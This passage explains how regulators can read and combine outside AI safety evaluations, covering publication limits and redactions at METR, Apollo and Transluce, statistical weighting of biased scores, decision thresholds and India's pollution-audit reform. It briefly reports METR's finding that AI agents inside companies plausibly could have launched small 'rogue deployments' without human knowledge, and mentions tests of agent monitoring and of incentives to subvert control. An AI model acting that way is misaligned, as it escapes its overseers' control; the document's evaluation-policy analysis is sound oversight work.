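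People also disagree about what counts as good news. Proof that AI was greatly speeding up Anthropic's research would worry a regulator but might please an investor. Rivals could also learn from it how to do the same.

### What evaluators can publish

Silence is hardest to interpret when the evaluator is under contract. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements at the time, which required outside testers to get OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. Their results on unreleased models and the terms of the contract were confidential. OpenAI said it reviewed their work for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers did publish. But if a tester published nothing, a reader could not tell whether it had found nothing, run out of time, or failed to get approval.

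METR's pilot of early 2026, which led to its Frontier Risk Report, improved on this. The four participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, and METR sent each company a private report before writing the public one. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly could have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

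Any company could leave the pilot silently, though, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Nothing suggests that any did, but the rule makes the set of participants harder to interpret. Suppose six companies had joined, three had received alarming private reports, and two of those three had left. Readers would see four companies, only one with an alarming report, and could not know that the true share was half.

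The companies could also redact or anonymise information about themselves, and METR disclosed a redaction only where it thought it highly relevant to its conclusions. Some of the deleted details supported METR's main claims, so the published case was somewhat weaker than the one METR had seen. METR also avoided inviting comparisons between the companies, and left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. That standard is reasonable if an evaluator applies it equally to flattering claims, but METR's need for good relations affected these decisions. METR stands by its conclusions, but if the report doesn't mention a particular company's faults, that is only weak evidence that there were none.

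The October review shows how much an evaluator can convey about evidence that the public can't see. Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models low as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They had much less faith in the safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

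Readers can't check the examples, but they know which direction the missing evidence would shift their view, and that is most of what they need to correct it. Anthropic had a veto over that review. It gave up the veto for the embedded team that started in October but kept the right to make narrow redactions.

In practice, redactions can still remove a lot of evidence, and they removed most of METR's best evidence on research speed in November. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's deletions included the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further acceleration. METR could say when a redaction mattered to a finding, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though some items were hard to describe without revealing them. It is unclear which way the missing evidence points. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's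 own researchers were unsure how to put it together.

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 are also more open than its contracts of a year earlier. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lets its four evaluators publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. The details vary:

- Apollo Research can expect requests to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to its statement in Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo Research establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo Research can tell readers so.
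- Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish results about such models, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains. It will report which requests for access OpenAI declined. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the full findings.

The restriction on internal models matters because a company's most capable model is often one it has not released. A public report on released models could therefore be reassuring while a report that only the committee reads is worrying.

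### How good the companies' reasons are

Anthropic says it does not publish everything because some information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. It said the November redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR passed on Anthropic's reason without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal."

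This reason fits the material, because competitors would like to have training metrics and the results of internal experiments. A company worried about a race has some public-spirited grounds for hiding them, as well as selfish ones. The reason would be much less convincing for a redacted count of how often the company's monitoring had failed, because that would help few competitors build a better model.

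*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers have long given software makers this time, because announcing a flaw before there is a fix helps attackers. That is a good reason to delay publishing the details of a flaw, but not to delay disclosing that a serious flaw exists. The delay also works only with a deadline. If a finding stays private for three months and the company releases a new model after two, a regulator may have to decide about that release without knowing about the finding.

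Even well-founded secrecy has drawbacks for everyone else. Cotra argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement, because there are no settled methods for measuring the risk of losing control of AI. When only one outside team has seen the evidence, no other outsider can assess it independently, however many people discuss the conclusion.

### A procedure for missing results

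Before reading an evaluation, a regulator should list the results that ought to exist, starting with the company's policy, its previous report and the evaluator's announced plan. Apollo Research, for example, has promised to assess four claims in two reports on its work at OpenAI. One claim is that training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' control. If the reports cover only three of the claims, readers will know that a promised assessment is missing.

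The next step is to note which evaluations are missing, after checking that they really are. METR's page of updates lists tests of the systems that monitor AI agents inside Anthropic (in March 2026) and OpenAI (in October), but none for Google or Meta. This gap may not be as suspicious as it looks, even though both companies took part in the Frontier Risk Report. The page is incomplete, since it leaves out that report too. Each test also took specialists three weeks, and METR may not have had the staff for more.

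The regulator should then ask the company and the evaluator, separately, about each gap:

1. Did anyone run the test, and when?
2. Who decided not to publish the result?
3. What harm would publication do, and would a summary or a bare score avoid it?
4. Has anyone outside the company seen the result, and did it change their conclusion?
5. If there is only a delay, when does it end?

A regulator with legal powers can also demand to see the result in confidence, and any regulator can record a refusal to answer. If the company won't say whether it ran a test that its own policy calls for, the reader can treat the silence as bad news and move towards the bottom of the earlier table.

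Finally, the uncertainty range has to widen to account for missing data. When a count is missing a few items, the simplest method is to calculate the lowest and highest results they could produce. If 18 of 20 staff answer "no" to a survey question, one answers "yes" and one doesn't reply, the share answering "yes" is between 5% and 10%. Counting the missing answer as a "no", as Anthropic did in its February survey, hides that range.

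When a test is missing, the reader has to estimate how likely its result would have been to change the estimate. Suppose a model succeeds at 40% of dangerous tasks in the published tests, with a typical error of 5 points, but a test with stronger elicitation is missing. The reader thinks there is a 30% chance that this test would have raised the rate by 20 points and a 70% chance that it would have made no difference. The best estimate then rises by 0.3 × 20 points, to 46%, and the typical error doubles to √(5² + 0.3 × 0.7 × 20²), or about 10 points.

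If an outside evaluator sees the missing result and reports that it changes nothing important, the reader might cut the 30% to 5%. The estimate then falls back to 41%, with a typical error of under 7 points. The 30% is a judgement, and it should reflect the company's past conduct. Twice in 2026, outsiders who saw Anthropic's non-public evidence found it somewhat less reassuring than the public version, once on research speed and once on monitoring. That is a reason to use a higher figure for Anthropic's next unpublished result, but it would be unfair to give a lower one to a rival that has never let outsiders make the comparison.

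## Combining the evaluations into one estimate

The four invented evaluators from the section on house effects now test a new model on the same dangerous tasks. The company reports that the model completes 30% of them, with a standard error (the typical size of the random error) of 5 points. The contractor reports 36% with a standard error of 6, the university 48% with 8, and the advocacy group 62% with 10. A rule applies if the model's true completion rate is above 50%, so a regulator needs one estimate of that rate and the chance that it is above 50%.

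Four common methods give very different answers, even before anyone corrects a score for a known lean.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Chance that the true level exceeds 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude everyone with a stake | 48.0 | 8.0 | 40% |
| Weight all four equally | 44.0 | 3.8 | 5% |
| Weight by precision | 38.2 | 3.3 | 0.02% |
| Widen every margin to fit the scatter | 42.0 | 6.3 | 10% |

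The chances assume that errors follow a bell curve and that the regulator had no opinion about the model before the tests.

### Excluding, averaging and weighting

Excluding conflicted sources leaves only the university, because the other three have something to gain. This is easy to defend in public and keeps the company's bias out of the estimate. But it discards the two most precise results, and a single score with a standard error of 8 gives little evidence about which side of a threshold 2 points away the true score is on. Any mistake the university made also directly affects the estimate.

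Equal weighting gives (30 + 36 + 48 + 62)/4, or 44. In *Forecast combinations*, Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) reviewed more than 50 years of research and found that simple averages are hard to beat. In a competition with 100,000 data series, an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly ones. The usual explanation is that analysts have to estimate better weights from past errors, and with a short history, mistakes in those estimates reduce accuracy more than the weighting improves it. *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023) adds that variability in the underlying forecasts can easily outweigh the effect of even large differences in weights. For short histories, Wang and colleagues recommend a simple average, weights that ignore correlations between errors, or an average that limits the influence of extreme values. Dropping the highest and lowest of the four scores gives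 42.

In theory, the best weights account for correlations. For two unbiased results with standard errors *s*₁ and *s*₂ and correlation *r*, the first should get a weight of (*s*₂² − *rs*₁*s*₂)/(*s*₁² + *s*₂² − 2*rs*₁*s*₂). If the company's and the contractor's errors have a correlation of 0.5, the company's result gets a weight of 68%. If the correlation is 0.9, the company's result gets 129% and the contractor's gets −29%, so the combined estimate is about 28%, lower than either score. That would be correct if the correlation were 0.9, but nobody knows these correlations well enough to rely on such an answer.

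Precision weighting ignores correlations and gives each result a weight of 1 divided by its squared standard error. The weights are 1/25, 1/36, 1/64 and 1/100, which add up to 0.0934. The company's result therefore gets 43% of the total weight, the contractor's 30%, the university's 17% and the advocacy group's 11%. The weighted mean is 38.2 and its standard error is 1/√0.0934, or 3.3. The threshold is 3.6 standard errors above the mean, which is why the chance is about 0.02%.

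That would be the right answer if the scores had only random error. They almost certainly have other errors too, because random error alone would make four such scores differ this much only about 2% of the time. Precision weighting also gives more weight to whoever can afford the most tests. If the company ran four times as many, its lean would not change, but its standard error would halve to 2.5, its share of the weight would rise to 75%, and the estimate would fall to 33.6.

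Cooke's expert panels provide modest support for weighting evaluators by track record, but few AI evaluators have enough scored claims to calculate the weights. A poor record is probably more useful as a reason to widen an evaluator's margin of error. If the truth has fallen outside an evaluator's 95% margins a third of the time, its next margin is too narrow. Widening that margin also reduces the result's weight in the combined estimate.

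### Shifting a result or widening its margin

Medical statisticians have worked on the same problem, because trials differ in quality as well as size. Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, point out that the size of a bias is usually uncertain, so the analyst should shift the result by the expected bias and widen its margin of error.

Many analysts only reduce the weight of weaker studies. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* (Villner and Bottai, 2025) describes a scheme that gives randomised trials a weight of 1, studies based on patient registries 0.5, and collections of individual cases 0.2. Turner and colleagues object that such weights don't account for the direction of a bias. A biased study with a weight of 0.2 still shifts the average in the direction of its bias, though by less.

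Suppose the lean in the company's score is about −8. Widening the margin to allow for an 8-point bias in either direction gives a standard error of √(5² + 8²), or 9.4, and a 95% range of about 12% to 48%. Shifting the score to 38 and allowing 4 points of doubt about the shift gives a standard error of 6.4 and a range of about 25% to 51%. The first range is wider but stops short of the threshold, because half of its extra width extends downward, where nobody thinks the true value lies.

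Shifting a score can also make it less accurate if the lean has changed or was never real. An 8-point shift helps whenever the true lean is more than 4 points in the same direction. If the estimated lean is −8 with a standard error of 4, there is about an 84% chance that the shift helps. For the university, whose estimated lean is +2 with a standard error of 5, the chance is only about 58%, though a 2-point shift can't do much harm. Shifting is therefore safer when an evaluator has leaned the same way in repeated comparisons. If the direction is a guess based on who paid, it is safer to widen the uncertainty instead.

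The standard way to widen the margins without shifting the scores is a random-effects model. It assumes that evaluators' leans scatter around zero, estimates their typical size from how much the scores differ beyond chance, and adds that to every margin. For the four scores, the usual formula puts the typical lean at about 10 points. This makes the weights much more equal (30%, 28%, 23% and 19%) and gives the estimate of 42.0. But four scores are too few to measure the typical lean well, and the method fails if most evaluators lean the same way.

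### How medicine adjusts for bias

Turner and colleagues tried their method on an injection given to pregnant women with Rhesus-negative blood to prevent sensitisation, in which the mother develops antibodies that can harm a later baby. Reviewers working for NICE, which advises Britain's health service on treatments, had found 11 relevant studies, most of them poor. Turner's team used eight, only one of which was a randomised trial.

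They began by writing down the exact question that NICE wanted to answer, and then described an ideal version of each study, free of flaws. The differences between the real study and the ideal one are internal biases, such as comparing treated women with women from an earlier period. The differences between the ideal study and NICE's question are external biases, such as a higher dose. For each bias, four assessors marked a range that they thought was twice as likely as not to contain its true size. The middle of the range gave the shift and its width gave the uncertainty:

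adjusted result = reported result − expected bias

adjusted variance = variance from random error + variance of the bias

If the adjusted results still differ by more than their adjusted variances would explain, the analyst adds a further term to each variance. The analyst then weights each result by 1 divided by its variance. Some biases, such as the bias from a higher dose, grow with the size of the effect, and Turner and colleagues adjusted for those by multiplying instead of subtracting.

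Before adjustment, the estimate was that the injection reduced the odds of sensitisation to 0.28 times their usual level (95% interval 0.17 to 0.46). After adjustment, the estimate was little changed at 0.25 (0.11 to 0.56), but its variance had almost tripled. Unexplained disagreement between the studies fell to zero, partly because their results were now closer together and partly because their margins of error were wider. Using each assessor's opinions separately gave estimates from 0.25 to 0.31, so the choice of assessor made little difference. However, all four assessors had helped write the paper, and a more varied group might have disagreed more.

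NICE had mostly relied on the two studies that best matched British practice, which gave a figure of 0.37. The adjustment affected those two studies the most, so excluding the others had made the evidence more relevant but not unbiased.

For AI, weak prompts and leaked answers would be internal biases. Testing last month's version would be an external bias, as would testing with the safeguards on when the regulator cares about determined attackers. For this procedure, assessors needed at least two hours per study, and one person needed at least three more to fill in the checklist of flaws.

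Welton, Ades and colleagues (2009), in *Models for potentially biased evidence in meta‐analysis using empirically based priors*, estimated bias from data instead of using assessors. They used earlier collections of trials to estimate how far results from trials at high risk of bias usually differ from those at low risk. Their model allows the bias to vary from trial to trial, and the average bias to vary from one medical question to another. The variation between questions limits how much biased studies can contribute. If the average bias in companies' results on a new kind of test is uncertain by 5 points, no number of company results can bring the standard error below 5. Welton and colleagues therefore saw little to gain from high-risk studies unless low-risk evidence is scarce, as it usually is in AI.

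Rhodes, Savović and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Adjusting trial results for biases in meta‐analysis*. For antidepressants in people with physical illnesses, the unadjusted odds ratio of 2.56 (1 means no effect) fell to 2.30 using data and 2.24 using opinion. For a treatment to prevent sepsis in small or premature babies, the odds ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.78 using data and 0.67 using opinion. Both adjustments weakened the case for each treatment, but by different amounts.

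Opinions about bias are also unreliable. When Rhodes and colleagues' assessors saw only descriptions of the trials, less than a fifth of the variation in their judgements reflected differences between trials. When they also saw data on typical biases, the share rose to 65% and 79% in the two examples, but people who look at the same data can agree and still be wrong. In *Agreement was moderate between data-based and opinion-based assessments of biases*, assessors compared pairs made up of the most and least biased trials in a group, according to the data, and judged 68% of the pairs equally biased.

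No one has a collection of AI evaluations large enough for Welton and colleagues' method. House effects measured on earlier models are the best substitute, because they at least come from the evaluators being compared.

### The calculation step by step

The four evaluators' house effects, measured against the average of all four, were −8, −4, +2 and +10. Suppose their standard errors are 4, 5, 5 and 7, mostly because past house effects may not apply to a new model. The regulator uses the house effects without shrinking them.

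| Evaluator | Score | Score minus house effect | Variance | Share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 30 | 38 | 5² + 4² = 41 | 42% |
| Contractor | 36 | 40 | 6² + 5² = 61 | 28% |
| University | 48 | 46 | 8² + 5² = 89 | 19% |
| Advocacy group | 62 | 52 | 10² + 7² = 149 | 11% |

The weights are 1/41, 1/61, 1/89 and 1/149, which add up to 0.0587. The weighted mean of the corrected scores is 41.7, with a standard error of 1/√0.0587, or 4.1. The 50% threshold is 8.3 points higher, or about 2.0 standard errors, so the chance that the true level exceeds it is about 2%.

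Correcting the scores has raised that chance about a hundredfold, from 0.02% to about 2%. Shifting the scores without widening their margins of error would have raised it only to about 0.4%. The rest of the increase comes from widening the margins to account for uncertainty in the corrections. The corrected scores also differ by no more than random error could explain.

Next, the regulator tries the university as the anchor, which raises every corrected score by 2 points. With the same margins, the estimate is 43.7 and the chance is about 6%.

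Finally, the regulator returns to the first anchor and allows for an error that all four evaluators share, typically about 5 points. Averaging doesn't reduce a shared error, so the regulator adds its full square after averaging, which raises the standard error to √(4.1² + 5²), or 6.5. The estimate stays at 41.7, but the threshold is now 1.3 standard errors away, and the chance that the true value lies beyond it is about 10%.

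### Which assumption matters most

Correcting for house effects changed the estimate most, by 3.5 points. Assuming a shared error left the estimate unchanged but had the largest effect on the chance, raising it from 2% to 10%. A regulator who published only the estimate would hide the effect of the shared error, which matters more for the rule.

Using the advocacy group as the anchor has a bigger effect than anything in that sequence. It raises every corrected score by 10 points compared with the first calculation, which makes the estimate 51.7 and the chance 66%.

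The shared error accounts for the possibility that the anchor is wrong. With an allowance of 5 points, a 10-point mistake is two standard errors, so it has only about a 2% chance of occurring in the direction that matters. That allowance is too small for a regulator who thinks there is a 20% chance that the advocacy group's scores are accurate. Combining the two anchors directly, without the shared error, gives 0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 66%, or about 15%.

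A regulator can also work backwards from the decision, calculating how large a bias would have to be to change it without estimating the actual bias. *A threshold analysis assessed the credibility of conclusions from network meta-analysis* (Caldwell, Ades and colleagues, 2016) examines how much bias would change which treatment doctors should recommend. *Sensitivity of treatment recommendations to bias in network meta‐analysis* (Phillippo, Dias and colleagues, 2017) derives a formula for this threshold, which divides the change in the combined estimate that would alter the decision by the suspect study's influence on that estimate.

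In the example, the corrected estimate is 8.3 points below the threshold of 50. The company has 42% of the weight, so its corrected score would have to be 20 points too low (8.3/0.415) for the estimate to reach 50 once the error was fixed. The contractor's score would have to be about 30 points too low, the university's 43 and the advocacy group's 73. If all four scores were too low by the same amount, 8.3 points would be enough. Arguing about one evaluator's bias is therefore unlikely to change which side of the threshold the estimate falls on.

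However, the answer depends on the decision rule. If the regulator acted whenever the chance of being above 50% reached 5%, then, ignoring shared error, the estimate would only have to rise to 43.2 to trigger action. An error of less than 4 points in the company's corrected score would be enough to raise it that far. Phillippo and colleagues recommend this kind of analysis for deciding which studies to examine closely, and here the first thing to examine would be the company's elicitation.

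### Findings that cannot be averaged

Evaluators often publish findings other than scores on a common scale, such as a list of ways around a model's safeguards, a complaint about a company's monitoring, or a verdict of "low risk". Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop of 22 experts and concluded that there is still no principled way to combine test results, incident records and expert judgement. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) also leaves open how to combine confidence from different kinds of evidence about one system.

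*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of research on failures in AI evaluation, follows sensible rules for mixed evidence. It doesn't average outcomes that don't match, and it compares findings in a structured way instead of counting the studies on each side. It also keeps companies' own documents separate from research papers. A company's report on a new model is good evidence of which tests the company says it ran, but it isn't independent evidence that the model is safer than a rival's.

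A verbal finding can still affect a numerical estimate if it concerns one of the numbers. Suppose an outside reviewer reads the company's logs and writes that its testers "made limited use of tools". That is a reason to trust the company's correction less. Raising the standard error of its house effect from 4 to 8 cuts the company's share of the weight from 42% to 25%. The estimate rises from 41.7 to 42.8, and the chance of exceeding the threshold rises from 2% to 6%, before any allowance for shared error.

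Other findings are direct evidence about whether the model is above the threshold, and the regulator can estimate how much more likely each one would be if it were. Suppose testers report that the model completed a dangerous task that wasn't in the test set, and the regulator judges this three times as likely for a model above 50% as for one below it. If the regulator previously put the chance that the model is above 50% at 10%, the odds rise from 1:9 to 3:9, which is a 25% chance. Because the factor of three is a guess, the regulator should also try 1.5 and 5, which give 14% and 36%. If the testers' report describes the same runs that produced the advocacy group's score, the regulator should not count those runs twice.

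Averaging is also wrong when evaluations measure different steps towards one harm. One evaluator may estimate a 20% chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards, and another a 20% chance that an attacker could use the model's help successfully. If the steps are independent, the chance of both is 4%. But attackers who can get past the safeguards are probably more skilled than most. If 60% of them could use the help, the chance of both is 12%. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that can combine test results with expert judgement and lets one step depend on another. Jackson and colleagues warn that such models need many more assumptions as they grow. The number of pairs that might be linked rises from 10 with five quantities to 45 with ten. Most current models assume that the quantities are independent.

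Some findings should be reported in words alongside the combined estimate. If a reviewer concludes that a company's methods would not detect a higher risk, adjusting the estimate by a few points does not properly convey that. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) suggests calculating the maximum confidence each kind of evidence can support, so that a safety argument claiming more would be unsound. How to combine these limits across different kinds of evidence is still unsolved.

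### Fixing the weights in advance

The four scores have so far produced chances from 0.02% to 66%, and an analyst could find a respectable argument for almost any of them. An analyst who had already seen the scores could defend precision weighting as the standard method if they wanted the model released, or argue that only the advocacy group had tried hard enough if they wanted it stopped. They could do either honestly, because people find arguments more convincing when they like the result.

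The best protection is to choose the method before the new scores arrive. This is quite practical, because house effects come from tests of earlier models. A short public plan should specify:

1. which evaluations will count, and what would disqualify one
2. the house effects, their standard errors and the anchor
3. how to calculate each score's standard error
4. the allowance for shared error
5. which result is the main one, and which alternatives will appear beside it.

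The third item matters because people can exploit a published formula. If the formula gives more weight to more precise evaluations, an evaluator can gain influence by understating its error, so the regulator should calculate the errors from the raw results.

Turner and colleagues' advice on assessors applies well here. Where possible, assessors should judge a study's biases without knowing its results. This is easiest for external biases, which can be judged from a description of the study's design. For politically sensitive decisions, the people affected should approve the assessors beforehand. Turner and colleagues also recommend publishing the completed checklists and estimated biases so that anyone who objects can redo the calculation.

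A plan can turn out to be wrong. If the logs show after the tests that the university counted half-finished tasks as successes, the regulator should not keep using the university's score just because it had planned to. The regulator can publish the planned result and the revised one together, with the reason for the change and the date the error was found.

Even a plan made in advance contains choices that other people would have made differently. Social scientists address this with multiverse analysis, in which they run every reasonable version of an analysis and report all the results. *Visualizing vastness* describes it as comparing the author's preferred estimate with the range of possible ones, and *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* recommends it because it leaves less room for selective reporting. Some multiverse analyses include thousands of versions, but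 half a dozen will usually be enough for four evaluators.

| Weights and corrections | Estimate | Chance above 50% | Chance with a shared error of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision weights, average as anchor (main result) | 41.7 | 2% | 10% |
| The same, with house effects shrunk to 3/8 | 39.9 | 0.7% | 6% |
| Equal weights, average as anchor | 44.0 | 10% | 19% |
| University counted twice for its record, average as anchor | 44.4 | 13% | 21% |
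| Precision weights, university as anchor | 43.7 | 6% | 17% |
| Precision weights, advocacy group as anchor | 51.7 | 66% | 60% |

Correcting the scores leaves the equal-weight estimate at 44, because house effects measured against the evaluators' average add up to zero. The correction can change this estimate only if house effects are measured against something other than that average.

The regulator chose how many rows to include and could have added three more with the advocacy group as anchor, so five of the six estimates being below 50 doesn't mean there is a five-in-six chance that the true value is. The table is more useful for showing where the disagreement comes from. Jackson and colleagues argue that, in general, differences between risk models show which assumptions matter most. Here, changing the weights moves the estimate by less than 3 points, while changing the anchor can move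 it by 10. Checking whether the advocacy group's successes were real would therefore do more to settle the estimate than further work on the weights.

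## Deciding what to do with a disputed estimate

A regulator can often decide what to do about a model while the evaluators are still arguing. Suppose acting costs *C*, and leaving a dangerous model alone causes a loss of *L* that acting would have prevented. If *p* is the chance that the model is above the threshold, doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × *L*. Acting is cheaper when

*p* > *C*/*L*

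In the example of the four evaluators, suppose that holding the model back until it has stronger safeguards costs €100 million, and that releasing it without them causes €2 billion of avoidable harm if it is dangerous. The harm is 20 times the cost, so the regulator should hold the model back if the chance that it is dangerous is above 5%. The corrected scores put that chance at 2%, 6% or 10%, depending on the anchor and the allowance for shared error. The regulator should allow the release at 2% and hold the model back at 6% or 10%, even though all three calculations put the model's most likely level below the threshold.

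Someone who believes the 10% figure should act if the loss is more than 10 times the cost, while someone who believes the 2% figure should act only if it is more than 50 times. If the loss is clearly 5 times the cost, or clearly 200 times, they can agree on what to do without settling which figure is right.

The loss should include only harm that acting would prevent. If the safeguards would stop half the harm, *L* falls to €1 billion and the line rises to 10%. The rule also assumes that harm jumps at the threshold, although a model that completes 49% of the dangerous tasks is almost as dangerous as one that completes 51%. A regulator who can estimate the harm at each level should instead compare the total expected harm with the cost of acting.

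### False alarms and the burden of proof

With a 5% threshold, most interventions will turn out to have been unnecessary. If a regulator holds back 100 models that each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, about 90 will be safe. Holding back all 100 costs €10 billion and prevents about €20 billion of harm, so the policy is worthwhile, but about 90 companies can truthfully say the regulator delayed a safe product.

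False alarms can also do harm beyond the delay. Companies and the public may take the next warning less seriously, and customers may switch to a less careful company's model. If these effects double *C*, the cost of acting, the threshold rises to 10%. But a company can release a delayed model later, while some harms are permanent. The regulator should include that permanence in *L* and still count the effects of false alarms in *C*.

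The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. If the regulator has to show that a model is more likely than not to be dangerous, the threshold for acting is 50%, which makes sense only when the loss from a dangerous model is about twice the cost of acting. If acting costs €100 million and the loss would be €2 billion, that standard would let a company release a model with a 40% chance of being dangerous, which means accepting an expected loss of €800 million to save €100 million.

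Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, would put more of the burden on developers. They want regulation to make companies state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, such as that the testers considered every serious threat, that the test tasks are good stand-ins for real harm, and that elicitation was adequate. They also think that many of these assumptions can't yet be justified well, so a strict version of the requirement would probably block some safe models. (Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned of catastrophe from AI, so their record needs an entry under mission.)

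A regulator can make the company responsible for producing the evidence without changing the threshold for action. The company has the model and the logs, so it can usually answer a question about elicitation more easily than anyone else. If it doesn't answer, the regulator raises its estimate of *p* to allow for the missing evidence and applies the same 5% threshold.

### When another test is worth the wait

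The regulator can also pay for better evidence before deciding. Suppose a new test has a 90% chance of flagging a model that is above the danger threshold and a 10% chance of wrongly flagging one that is below it. If the model has a 10% chance of being above the threshold, the chance of a flag is 18% (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). Acting only when the test flags the model costs €18 million on average. There is also a 1% chance that the model is dangerous and the test misses it, which adds an expected €20 million. The total is €38 million, compared with €100 million for acting straight away, so the test is worth up to €62 million.

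| Chance of danger before the test | Best choice without the test | Expected cost without the test (€ million) | Expected cost with it | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 40 | 16 | 24 |
| 6% | Act | 100 | 27 | 73 |
| 10% | Act | 100 | 38 | 62 |
| 60% | Act | 100 | 100 | 0 |

The test is most valuable when the chance of danger is close to the threshold at which the regulator would act. Using the advocacy group as the anchor and allowing for shared error put that chance at 60%. The test is worth nothing at that level, because even a reassuring result would leave a 14% chance of danger and the regulator would still act. This test can change the decision only if the chance beforehand is between about 0.6% and 32%.

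These values don't yet include the delay. Suppose that holding the model back costs €10 million a month, and that a dangerous model would do its €2 billion of harm evenly over a year. At a 10% chance of danger, leaving the model in use during the test costs about €15 million a month in expected harm, counting only the dangerous models that the test will catch. Holding the model back is cheaper, and a €12 million test is worth a delay of up to five months. At a 2% chance, leaving the model in use costs only about €3 million a month, so the company can release it while the test runs. The same test is then worth waiting about four months for.

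The new test must also be able to find the mistake the regulator is worried about. In the example, running the same tasks again with the same prompts would repeat the shared error. The regulator should read the advocacy group's logs before paying for any new test, since the choice of anchor matters most.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Some of the best evidence on how to get honest results from paid evaluators comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. A 1996 court order required highly polluting plants there to hire outside auditors to measure their emissions. The plants chose and paid their auditors, though the state's pollution regulator recertified audit teams every two years, could strike off auditors who filed false reports, and barred audit firms from auditing the same plant more than three years in a row. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit that would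 cost about 40,000 to do properly at a typical textile plant, which suggests that many auditors were not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. Of the 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, they randomly chose about half for a new system with four parts:

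- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees per plant, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeats back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

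The other plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the experiment, the researchers had the colleges back-check some of these plants too, without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported that 93% of the plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59% of the back-checks exceeded it. The false readings clustered just below the limit. In the auditors' reports, 73% of particle readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% in the back-checks. Across all pollutants, the auditors had falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit.

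The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some firms audited plants under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution at the plants in the new one. The same firms behaved differently under different incentives, so replacing bad auditors with good ones can't explain the improvement. They still weren't fully honest. Under the new system, 39% of their particle readings were just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

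The plants' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations on average, which J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives as 28%. The size of the fall depends partly on a few very dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made almost all of the cuts, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because more accurate reports changed behaviour only where the regulator was likely to act on them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when pollution was over ten times the limit.

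Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, though they counted only part of what the plants spent on cutting pollution. They couldn't separate the effects of the reform's four parts, because every plant in the new system got all of them. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonuses began, which suggests that the bonuses made the audits more accurate. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. If a plant can still choose its auditor, a flat fee won't stop it looking for a lenient one, and without back-checks an auditor can take both the fee and a bribe.

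In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment and fixed fees statewide. However, 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019) reports that the regulator had not introduced on-site rechecks four years later, so Gujarat was running a version of the reform that the experiment had not tested.

### Which parts would work for AI

*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes the closest equivalent to Gujarat's central fund. Each leading AI company would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or roughly $10 million to $50 million at the time. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, choose and pay the evaluators, and rotate them after a set period.

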